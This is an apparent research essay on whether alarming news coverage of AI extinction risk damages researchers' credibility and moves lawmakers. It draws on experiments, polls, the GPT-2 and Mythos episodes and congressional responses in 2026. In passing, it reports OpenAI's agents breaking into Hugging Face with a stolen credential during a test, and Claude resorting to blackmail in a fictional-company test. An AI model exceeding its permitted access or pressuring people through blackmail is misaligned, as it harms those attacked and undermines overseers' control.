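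On balance, the defenders are right that the warnings were news and that ignoring them would have left the public less well informed. But newsworthiness didn't excuse reporters from examining the predictions. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that a company can lose control of its agents during a test. It is much weaker evidence for any particular probability of extinction, because the known damage was modest and going from a stolen credential to human extinction would require many further steps, which experts dispute. A story could report the attack as fact and Hubinger's figure as one informed person's guess, alongside other experts' far lower and higher guesses.

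It could also include Hubinger's view that the models of the time were low-risk. A reader given only the 10% might reasonably have concluded that the chatbots they already used were about to become lethal, which Hubinger did not believe.

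## Does sensational coverage cost safety researchers their credibility?

When an AI scare fades, readers may blame the researcher in the story for exaggeration that someone else added. A person who learns that Claude's famous blackmail took place at a fictional company might feel that Anthropic's researchers tricked them, even though headline writers left that detail out. Researchers can also lose standing among other scientists, as K. Eric Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology, did as lurid stories grew up around his ideas.

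Researchers could also lose credibility without anyone misquoting them. If they warn of catastrophe in 2023 and again in 2026, and life goes on much as before, people may stop listening.

### Ten videos

*The hype effect*, an experiment from 2025, tested whether hype in the news harms the people it features. It randomly assigned 622 people in the United States to watch one of ten videos about AI. The videos differed in topic (self-driving cars or finance), level of hype (neutral, low or high), outcome (good or bad) and source (neutral, an international broadcaster or a scientific institution). Afterwards, viewers reported their emotions and rated the message and the credibility of scientists, journalists and the source.

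Neither the amount of hype nor the kind of outcome had much direct effect on scientists' credibility. Ratings of journalists and sources depended more on viewers' attitudes to AI, their emotions and who had made the video. Women rated the sources as more trustworthy than men did. Viewers who felt more anxious gave lower ratings to scientists, journalists and sources.

Hype could still do harm indirectly, by making people anxious and therefore distrustful. But the experiment controlled which videos people watched, not how anxious they were, so it can't establish that anxiety causes distrust. Anxious people may already be warier of everyone, or a video that seems unreliable may make its viewers uneasy.

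The experiment was also fairly small for its design. About 62 people watched each video, so a comparison of any two videos would usually fail to detect a difference smaller than half a standard deviation, although comparisons that pool several videos are more sensitive. The experiment used ten videos, but covering every combination of topic, hype, outcome and source would have taken 36, so the effects of these features are harder to separate.

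The study's largest limitation here is that it covered self-driving cars and finance, which are very different subjects from human extinction. A researcher who warns of extinction is usually asking governments to restrain a whole industry, and people may hold that researcher to a higher standard than an engineer who is too enthusiastic about a car. Because the study used only one video, it also can't show how people respond to repeated warnings.

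Experiments with fearful or unfavourable articles hint at some loss of credibility. Readers in Johanna's experiment found the fearful article on existential risk less credible than the hopeful one, and the unfavourable article in the *Science Communication* experiment slightly lowered confidence in science in general. But neither experiment measured trust in the researchers who give the warnings.

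Exaggerated coverage might help scientists' credibility, at least for a while. In *Trusting but forgetting impressive science*, Pfänder, de Rouilhan and Mercier propose that people trust scientists because their findings are impressive, and keep trusting them after forgetting the findings. Two experiments with 696 people in Britain supported this. An exaggerated story could presumably leave the same good impression if readers never learn that it was exaggerated.

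Admitting uncertainty seems to do researchers little harm. Torres Vera, in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, summarises a 2022 study by Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke in which describing research as certain or uncertain hardly changed people's trust in it. Researchers seemed more objective when they disclosed the uncertainty themselves, but participants trusted the study less when outside scientists pointed it out. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024) found across five studies with 2,034 participants that people trust scientists more when they think those scientists know they could be wrong.

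If this holds for AI, a reporter who cuts a researcher's own caveat harms the researcher both by making the claim sound more certain than intended and by letting a critic present the same caveat as a correction.

### After the siren

Weather forecasters have much more experience with false alarms than AI safety researchers do. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning no tornado follows in the warned area.

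Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false, even after accounting for other differences between the storms. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false warnings was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

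Survey results are less consistent. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states and found no sign that a county's record of false alarms affected whether people sheltered. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who perceived more false alarms were more likely to say they took protective action.

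Simmons and Sutter's evidence is harder to dismiss in one respect, because it uses deaths, which don't depend on what people tell an interviewer. But places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways the analysis missed. Overall, false alarms seem to reduce compliance only sometimes, and people seem to keep heeding a warning system even when most of its warnings are wrong.

That is mildly good news for AI researchers, but the comparison is limited. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, and then everyone can see whether it came true. A warning about AI may cover a decade or have no deadline.

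Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% risk of human extinction within ten years shows why such forecasts are hard to judge early. If the risk is exactly 10% and spread evenly over the decade, humanity has a 97% chance of surviving the first three years. Someone who puts the ten-year risk at only 0.1% would put that chance at nearly 100%. Surviving three years is therefore very weak evidence of who is right, but a reader could easily take it as proof that Hubinger was wrong.

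Marcus Williams's reported figure of 70% within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, is much easier to test. If those conditions hold and nothing happens, Williams should lose some credibility, because the forecast gave that outcome only a 30% chance. But Hubinger might lose some too. The National Weather Service issues every official tornado warning and has one record, whereas newspaper readers may group a hundred different forecasters together as "AI people" and judge them all by whoever was boldest.

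Judging by the polls, the public doesn't seem to have lost patience with warnings about AI after those of 2023. Americans' worry about AI ending the human race did fall after that year, as it might after a false alarm, but it had risen most of the way back by mid-2025. That recovery would be hard to explain if people had permanently dismissed the warnings as nonsense.

Including probabilities in warnings may help people keep trusting them after false alarms. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that sometimes predicted ice when none came. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change whether they followed the advice. Participants who were also given the probability of freezing followed the advice more and made better decisions. But they could learn over many nights how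 to act on a 30% chance of frost, and that kind of repeated experience isn't possible with a 10% chance of extinction.

### Are the warnings marketing?

A researcher can also lose credibility if people think a warning is advertising. Vinsel aimed his complaint about criti-hype mainly at outside academics and journalists who had accepted the companies' boasts, such as the claim that social media could steer users' behaviour. Their warnings help the companies, because an advertiser who reads that Facebook can control minds has a reason to buy space there.

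In 2026, some critics accused AI companies of hyping the dangers of their own technology. Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an essay for the campaign group Pull The Plug, redefines criti-hype as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) argues that stories about rogue agents attract the press and impress investors, while the companies pose the greater threat. The summary of Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls the danger to humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself".

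Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." Serazio is responding to the post announcing Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which included the line "This is not a marketing stunt." OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and investors want to hear that they are buying into the most powerful technology in history.

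Serazio claims only that the warnings help to sell AI, not that the people giving these warnings disbelieve them. Either claim could be true without the warnings being false.

Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that extinction warnings help to sell AI. In a study of more than seventy AI commercials, Serazio found themes of efficiency and of empowerment for entrepreneurs, and describes adverts in which AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. When AI companies pay for airtime, they seem to think that everyday uses sell better than warnings of catastrophe. Investors and television viewers may respond to different messages, but nobody has tested whether extinction warnings raise a company's value.

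The warnings also make restrictions more likely. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Jones answers that regulation can protect large companies by raising costs for smaller rivals. That's plausible for paperwork and licences, but the argument is weak for a halt to the most powerful systems, because the leading companies would have the most to lose.

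Some people who give these warnings have given up jobs or money to do so. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take them. People willing to give up that much are probably sincere rather than promoting their former employer, but they could still be wrong, and a dramatic resignation can also bring fame.

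People outside the companies say much the same. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and another pioneer of the field, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023. The day before Zeteo published Marx's essay, it ran one by the researcher Nate Soares, who argued that the threat is real. Outsiders can have their own interests, such as selling books or winning research grants, but they don't usually benefit from a higher Anthropic share price.

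Ball's summary also has the history backwards, because the AI industry didn't invent the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first machine much cleverer than people would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argued at length that such machines could be dangerous. AI companies have made the idea far more prominent, and their chief executives' signatures in 2023 helped a great deal.

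Even Jones accepts that rogue AI could help build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, so Jones's disagreement with Coxon and Hubinger is partly about how extensive the damage would be.

### Whom do people distrust?

Landymore reports that in Politico's September 2026 poll of more than 2,000 American adults, 26% thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt. Some of the other 74% may have had no opinion rather than believing the warnings were sincere. People who suspect a stunt may still believe in the danger, which is consistent with Serazio's argument.

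Trust in the people who run AI companies is much lower. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% answered "not so much", and 3% had a lot. Gallup found in 2026 that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined.

Many people evidently find the danger of AI believable without trusting the executives who describe it. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders, so at least 47% of respondents held both views. Some may find the danger more believable because they don't trust the people in charge.

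Few polls ask separately about researchers, but those that do are more relevant. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, asked whom people trusted most for guidance on AI safety. University AI researchers and international bodies ranked highest, followed by AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents said they trusted nobody.

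So distrust of AI executives doesn't seem to extend to everyone who studies AI. But the survey grouped company executives with engineers and had no separate category for safety researchers at companies. Hubinger, who works for Anthropic, would presumably be counted with the executives and engineers, even though his job is to find out what could go wrong. The survey also ranked sources against each other, so even the most trusted source may not be trusted much.

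Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 30% trusted nobody to keep AI safe, compared with 20% overall. This resembles the link between anxiety and lower credibility in the hype experiment, and it has the same weakness. The distrust may cause the concern, since people who trust nobody to keep AI safe have good reason to be concerned. Ignorance alone doesn't explain the distrust, because 26% of those who knew most about current AI also trusted nobody.

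*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), by Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues, used a national panel of US adults to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences.

That could help safety researchers, whose job is to study unintended consequences, if the public can tell them apart from the people building the systems. It could hurt them if the public sees both groups simply as "AI scientists". People's choice of media predicted their views of climate scientists much better than their views of AI scientists. This is some evidence against the idea that sensational outlets have ruined AI scientists' reputation, although it could also mean that all outlets gave people a similar impression.

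None of these surveys asked the same people about safety researchers before and after a media scare. A pollster could do this cheaply by asking separate questions about university researchers, safety staff at AI companies and AI executives, then asking the same people again after the next wave of headlines.

### Too dangerous to release, twice

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. It published only a small version, about a twelfth the size of the full model, because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The Guardian reported in its headline that the system "may be too dangerous to release, say creators". OpenAI was less certain in its announcement, where it called the decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

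Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld the full version of GPT-2. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates released their own version of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Critics have used GPT-2 as an example of crying wolf ever since. The warning was a false alarm about that particular model, or at least an excessive precaution, and readers who remember only the headline will remember it that way. But it has held up as a warning about where the technology was going, because people did use later models to produce large amounts of online spam and fake articles.

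Seven years later, in April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-written the GPT-2 paper, which made it easy to suspect a repeat of the GPT-2 episode.

This time, outsiders had much better evidence to examine. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of that evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. But Epoch AI thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

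On the earlier trend, a model this good at exploiting flaws would have arrived around November 2026. A seven-month lead is a sensible reason to let defenders use it first, but it doesn't make the model a weapon that nobody else could have built for years. The same month, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, so its quick release doesn't prove, as a sceptic might claim, that the danger was never serious.

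OpenAI based its caution about GPT-2 in 2019 mostly on what people might do with fluent text, which nobody could measure well in advance. Anthropic's claim about Mythos concerned a specific skill that others could test, and a good part of it held up. Three months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack can't confirm Anthropic's claim because it involved another company's models, but it did show that people were wrong to dismiss talk of AI hacking as a sales pitch because of GPT-2.

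## Do lawmakers respond to the coverage?

Alarming coverage can affect politicians in three ways. It can get their attention, which shows up in speeches, hearings and questions to companies. It can change what they believe about AI, and it can lead them to change the law. One effect doesn't guarantee the next. A senator who thinks the idea of AI causing human extinction is absurd might still hold a hearing on it for the publicity, then vote against every bill that follows.

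Most of the research measures attention, because it is the easiest of the three to count.

### Stories and fact sheets

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, describe a field experiment on more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they sent each office one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, others offered expert information, and the control emails gave only the think tank's background. Half the versions stressed technological competition and half stressed ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the US and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*).

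The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI policy. Compared with the control emails, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, a gap too small to show that either worked better. These increases are relative, so if 10 of every 100 control offices had engaged, the stories would have raised that to about 13.4 and the expert information to 12.8.

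Lawmakers' offices in both parties showed as much interest in ethics as in competition. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond, and so were offices in legislatures with more staff and money.

A story can get a legislator's office to look at AI, but a plain fact sheet works about as well, so the experiment offers little evidence that politicians need drama before they take notice. It is a limited guide to how they respond to news coverage. It used invitations from a think tank rather than newspaper articles, an assistant may have done the clicking, and clicks don't measure what anyone believed afterwards.

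Another experiment tested news more directly, though on other subjects. For *Which information do politicians pay attention to*, Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg emailed candidates about four weeks before an election and offered them a report on climate change or public schools. Each email highlighted either public concern, rival parties' attention, news stories or statistics. According to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*, statistics and public opinion drew the most interest.

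### Five million tweets

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) looked at what members of Congress chose to talk about. The data covered 2017 to 2019 and included 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. Schiff used keywords to find messages about innovation, ethics and international competition.

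Schiff then estimated how much more Congress tweeted about AI in weeks when the public discussed it more or the newspaper covered it more. The table shows the change in congressional tweets associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in public discussion or newspaper coverage. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Subject of the messages | More public tweets | More *New York Times* articles |
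|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22%* | +13%* |
| Innovation | +20%* | +18%* |
| Ethics | +13% | +14% |
| International competition | +4% | +4% |

Congress tweeted about AI fewer than seven times in an average week, so the 22% amounts to one or two extra tweets.

Schiff asked whether politicians listened to the public especially closely on ethics, and found no sign that they did. But the results don't rule out public influence on that topic. A rough calculation from the P value gives a plausible range for the effect of about −5% to +31%, which includes the figure for AI in general.

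The people tweeting about AI were hardly a cross-section of the public. Only about 5% of their tweets touched on ethics, while 19% were about innovation, which suggests they were enthusiasts and people with something to sell. Over the three years, ethics rose from almost nothing to about half of Congress's AI tweets, but it only reached about 8% of the public's.

Schiff warns that the figures do not prove cause and effect, since an outside event could prompt all three groups to post or publish in the same week. A second analysis covered the public, Congress and the *Times* together and tested whether one group's messages came before another's. It still found that the public led Congress, but the newspaper's lead over Congress became too uncertain to rely on. An increase in *Times* articles was not accompanied by more tweets from the public, so there is no evidence here that the newspaper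 influenced Congress by way of the public.

Research on issues other than AI also finds that the press has a secondary influence on lawmakers. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators take cues from constituents and national politicians. Regional media had a more moderate effect, according to PoliSciData.

### What legislators already believed

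*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT appeared. It found that 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, while the rest agreed that its benefits were tremendous and its risks would not be too hard to deal with. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers, but 67% of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

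Only about 2% of the legislators invited to take the survey replied, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Even so, the survey is a useful warning against assuming that headlines caused legislators' concern. Anyone who first polled legislators in 2023, or in September 2026, would have found plenty of concern and might easily have made that assumption.

Jacobson and colleagues also traced how four early state laws came about. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to regulate software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting the bill. Its members had reason to help because they lose business when courts release people without bail. Some legislators became more interested after hearing about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health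 programme for people on low incomes. A requirement that the software be free of bias had started an argument about race, so the sponsor dropped it. The legislature then unanimously passed the remaining requirement that makers open their software to public inspection.

A threatened industry, a local scandal and a willingness to compromise explain that law quite well without any help from sensational journalism.

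Exaggeration could affect how many bills politicians introduce. *Salience, scientific uncertainty and the agenda setting power* (2021) examined genetically modified food, HPV vaccination, and indoor tanning. Lawmakers introduced more bills on an issue when it was prominent, and fewer when the coverage reported more scientific uncertainty. If the same is true of AI, a reporter who cuts the caveats from a story makes a bill slightly more likely. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and most bills never become law.

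### Who explained AI to the Senate?

Politicians also learn about AI from the people they invite to explain it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony.

Leach overstates the technology industry's presence by describing the witnesses as overwhelmingly from it. Of the 21 witnesses Leach lists, eight represented only technology companies. Three more, including Yoshua Bengio, had mixed labels, and two had left the industry. Companies were still the largest group on the list, and nobody spoke for a trade union.

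Leach finds three narratives that industry witnesses promoted and senators accepted: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in line with American values, which would suffer if China took the lead.

The claim that AI could help cure cancer lost its caveats between two hearings, much as health findings do between the journal and the newspaper, though no journalist needed to be involved. In the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped AI would "one day" help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't do so. In the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

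The evidence on inevitability is weaker. Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told senators that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got the image from Dally. He may have got it from newspapers, which also tended to treat AI's arrival as unavoidable, or it may just be a cliché. Leach grouped statements by theme and didn't trace where each speaker got them, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

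Fear and resignation went together in these hearings. Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, and also that development would not be paused. A politician who believes both is alarmed but still has no reason to vote for a pause.

### Ian Hogarth and the Bletchley summit

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, wrote an alarming article about AI and later took charge of part of the British government's response. The *Financial Times* published the long essay on 13 April 2023, headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Hogarth argued that a few companies were racing, with very little oversight, to build machines they might not be able to control. He also disclosed that he had invested in AI companies.

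| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT |
| 13 April | The *Financial Times* publishes Hogarth's essay |
| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce an initial £100 million |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official statement mentions "existential threats" |
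| 30 May | AI researchers and executives publish the one-sentence extinction statement |
| 7 June | The government announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The government appoints Hogarth to chair the taskforce |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

The documents record one link between the warnings and the prime minister. After the extinction statement, Sunak said that people would be concerned by reports comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that the government was looking at this very carefully. He quoted the statement in a speech on 26 October. So the warnings had reached him, and he expected the public to have heard them too. It is unclear whether he would have called a summit without the warnings, since he had met the three chief executives a week before the statement came out and they could have told him much the same.

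It is an inference that the essay got Hogarth his job. The government had announced the taskforce the month before the essay appeared, so the essay can't explain why the taskforce existed. Hogarth was also already known to people who followed AI policy. He had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, and Leach credits an essay of his from that year with coining the term "AI nationalism". But he was appointed only nine weeks after the *Financial Times* essay, which was prominent enough that the people who chose him had very likely read or heard about it, and it probably helped. An account from someone involved in the choice would settle whether it did.

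If the essay did help, it did so by persuading a handful of people close to the government, and that would not have shown up in opinion polls or article counts.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, with Hogarth as its chair. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed in a declaration that the most capable AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the declaration did not bind them to act. In his October speech, Sunak had promised not to "rush to regulate" and said that AI was not a risk people needed to be "losing sleep over".

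### Congress before the September warnings

Members of Congress were talking about AI and destruction months before the headlines of autumn 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable on 16 April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether America might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on ordinary people. Many of the lawmakers were worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's new Mythos model. Others asked about fake pornography, energy use and how to attract AI firms to their districts.

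Policymakers were already working on AI before the July break-in at Hugging Face. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* covers two of these earlier efforts, an executive order that set up voluntary testing of the most advanced models and a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

Publicity was certainly one reason lawmakers took an interest in AI. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*, the Democratic consultant Eddie Vale says that when a technology is "in the news a lot", ambitious politicians "love to go running towards the light". NOTUS counts hundreds of AI bills in Congress, few of which have passed. Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, instead attributes the interest to constituents who keep asking about AI. Trahan cites the "earth-shattering" news that arrives almost every week.

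### After the September warnings

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a burst of activity. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, gathers what politicians and companies were doing around 10 September:

| Response | What reportedly prompted it |
|---|---|
| Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiate a bipartisan safety bill | Coxon's resignation |
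| Senator Josh Hawley sends OpenAI 16 questions and plans an investigation | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Representative Ted Lieu repeats his call for a "kill switch" rule | Coxon's resignation |
| Representative Bill Foster pushes for a House committee on AI | Voters' concern |
| OpenAI urges congressional offices to "act now" on safety legislation | Advances in AI |

Senator Bernie Sanders was also planning a bill to ban superintelligence, as well as a private briefing for colleagues with Geoffrey Hinton.

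The bipartisan bill is the best evidence that the warnings themselves moved legislators. Hundreds of people leave AI companies every year without attracting the Senate's attention, so this resignation mattered because it became news. But the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor and may have wanted the bill to sound urgent. Klobuchar and Cruz also didn't need Coxon to introduce them to the subject, since they had sponsored a law together in 2025 against sexual images published without consent, including those made with AI.

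Hawley was investigating a real incident that OpenAI had publicly disclosed, so he could have acted without reading any alarming articles. His letter became public about seven weeks after the disclosure. That delay doesn't prove that he was waiting for the headlines, because METR's findings on the attack came out in the meantime and Congress takes most of August off.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI safety laws soon after the break-in and the resignation. One sets up independent organisations to assess the risks of new models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills early in 2025, before either event, so the laws did not originate as a response to them.

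Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" on AI appeared in Common Dreams alongside a poll on the risk to humanity. News stories often pair politicians' statements with polls in this way. Coverage of a poll gives politicians a reason to speak, and reporters then write about what they said.

### "Hoax"

President Trump responded to the warnings by rejecting them. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said on or before 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction, in a week when AI company staff, members of Congress and the European Union were all calling for limits. Three days later he went further in a series of posts, quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and argued that the only guardrail AI needs is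 a strong and smart president.

In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) connects this to Trump's older grievances, since Trump put fears about AI in the same category as the Russia investigation and climate change. This view also suited his allies. His adviser David Sacks had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and suggested with his podcast co-hosts that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" timed for the election.

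Calling something a hoax implies that somebody made it up, which is a much stronger claim than calling it unlikely. The attack on Hugging Face was not made up, since OpenAI admitted it and METR investigated it. Trump had a better point when he asked why the leaders of an industry would demand rules that could ruin them, though they may have meant what they said. Dario Amodei had just warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over "the entire internet". That prediction can be checked, but not before March 2027.

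The warnings succeeded in setting the agenda, because the president spent a day posting about their subject. But they failed as persuasion and may have backfired. Once Trump had declared the danger a hoax, any Republican who took it seriously was publicly disagreeing with him.

Trump's later actions were less consistent than his posts. On 26 September, he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on AI safety and to call the technology by the more dramatic name "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The first meeting was due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But within a week Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on safety and instead announcing a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls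 to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

In November, Trump opposed global AI rules at a summit in Shenzhen, while Xi argued for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two presidents did agree that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen notes that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

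This evidence doesn't show what Trump privately believes. He would have little reason to discuss the danger with Xi if he thought it was entirely imaginary, but he might have agreed to the talks for the sake of the trade negotiations going on at the same time.

### Incidents, polls, lobbying or coverage?

Public concern about AI helps explain why senators thought the subject worth their time two months before an election. It can't explain why they got busy in one particular week, because it had barely changed for six months. Quinnipiac found Americans about as gloomy about AI in March 2026 as in September.

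Lobbying better explains what happens to proposals than when they appear. In the newsletter *AI #170*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Sacks and others stopped an earlier version of the president's executive order, which shows how much a few well-placed people can do without any public argument. Groups backed by the AI industry spent millions on both sides of the New York primary that Alex Bores lost in June after campaigning on AI regulation. OpenAI sent its emails to Congress on 9 September, during the uproar. Lobbyists know that an old request gets a better hearing when the subject is in the news.

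It is hard to separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of the events it describes. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg did this for about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They found that the US was less likely to send relief when a disaster happened during the Olympic Games or other big news. The Olympics don't make an earthquake any less deadly, so the difference must come from the missing coverage. This is strong evidence that coverage can change what a government does, at least when the decision costs little and has few opponents. The finding may not apply to AI regulation, which has powerful opponents, and there have been far too few serious AI incidents to run a similar study.

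Most plausibly, the resignation and its coverage determined when politicians acted in September 2026, and the break-in gave them a concrete event to cite. The break-in made Coxon's warning much harder to dismiss. Hawley would probably have had questions for OpenAI even without the coverage, but it is hard to see three senators rushing to negotiate a bill that week without it.

### The race with China

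Stories of a race with China also raise alarm, but they usually come with advice against slowing down, because doing so could let China win. Trump made this argument in September, when he claimed that China was the only one happy about the "conspiracy" against AI.

Politicians do use the argument, but there is little evidence that they get it from the news. In Schiff's data, the share of Congress's AI tweets about competition with other countries grew from almost none in 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2019. This growth had no detectable connection with what the public or the *New York Times* was discussing. Schiff suggests that members may have been listening to military and foreign policy experts. At the Senate hearings, company witnesses were often the ones who raised the subject. Dally asked for a balance between security and "preserving the U.S. lead", and Rijul Gupta, who runs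 a company that detects faked media, warned against copying China's regulations.

The AI race doesn't have to be an argument for putting speed first. At the April roundtable, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that America could lose its edge if Congress *failed* to act on security. Altman, who runs one of the main competitors, wrote in September that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness" and asked the government for help with international coordination. Hogarth's 2023 headline presented the race itself as the problem. Legislators also don't seem especially responsive to stories about China, since state offices responded just as readily to emails about ethics.

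Whether a slowdown would give China the lead depends on numbers that people making these arguments usually leave out. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and pause for six while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Americans would still be two months ahead afterward, but if they had started only four months ahead, they would be two months behind. The loss would be smaller in both cases if Chinese companies partly rely on copying American models, and there would be none if both countries paused together. A politician who hears only that there is a race can't tell which of these situations the country is in.

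No experiment has tested whether stories about an AI race with China change how legislators vote. Researchers could partly test this with Schiff and Schiff's method, by sending some legislative offices an article about China's progress and others an article about a safety failure, then asking both groups whether they would support a delay for testing. Until someone does this, it is best to treat the race as an argument that politicians find useful when they already want faster AI development.

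## What did coverage of nanotechnology do to public fear and to law?

Congress passed its main law on nanotechnology in November 2003, after an essay, a bestselling novel and a series of newspaper stories had suggested that the technology might destroy life on Earth. Few members of the public were frightened, but some scientists and business leaders expected the public to panic, and their worry probably changed the law.

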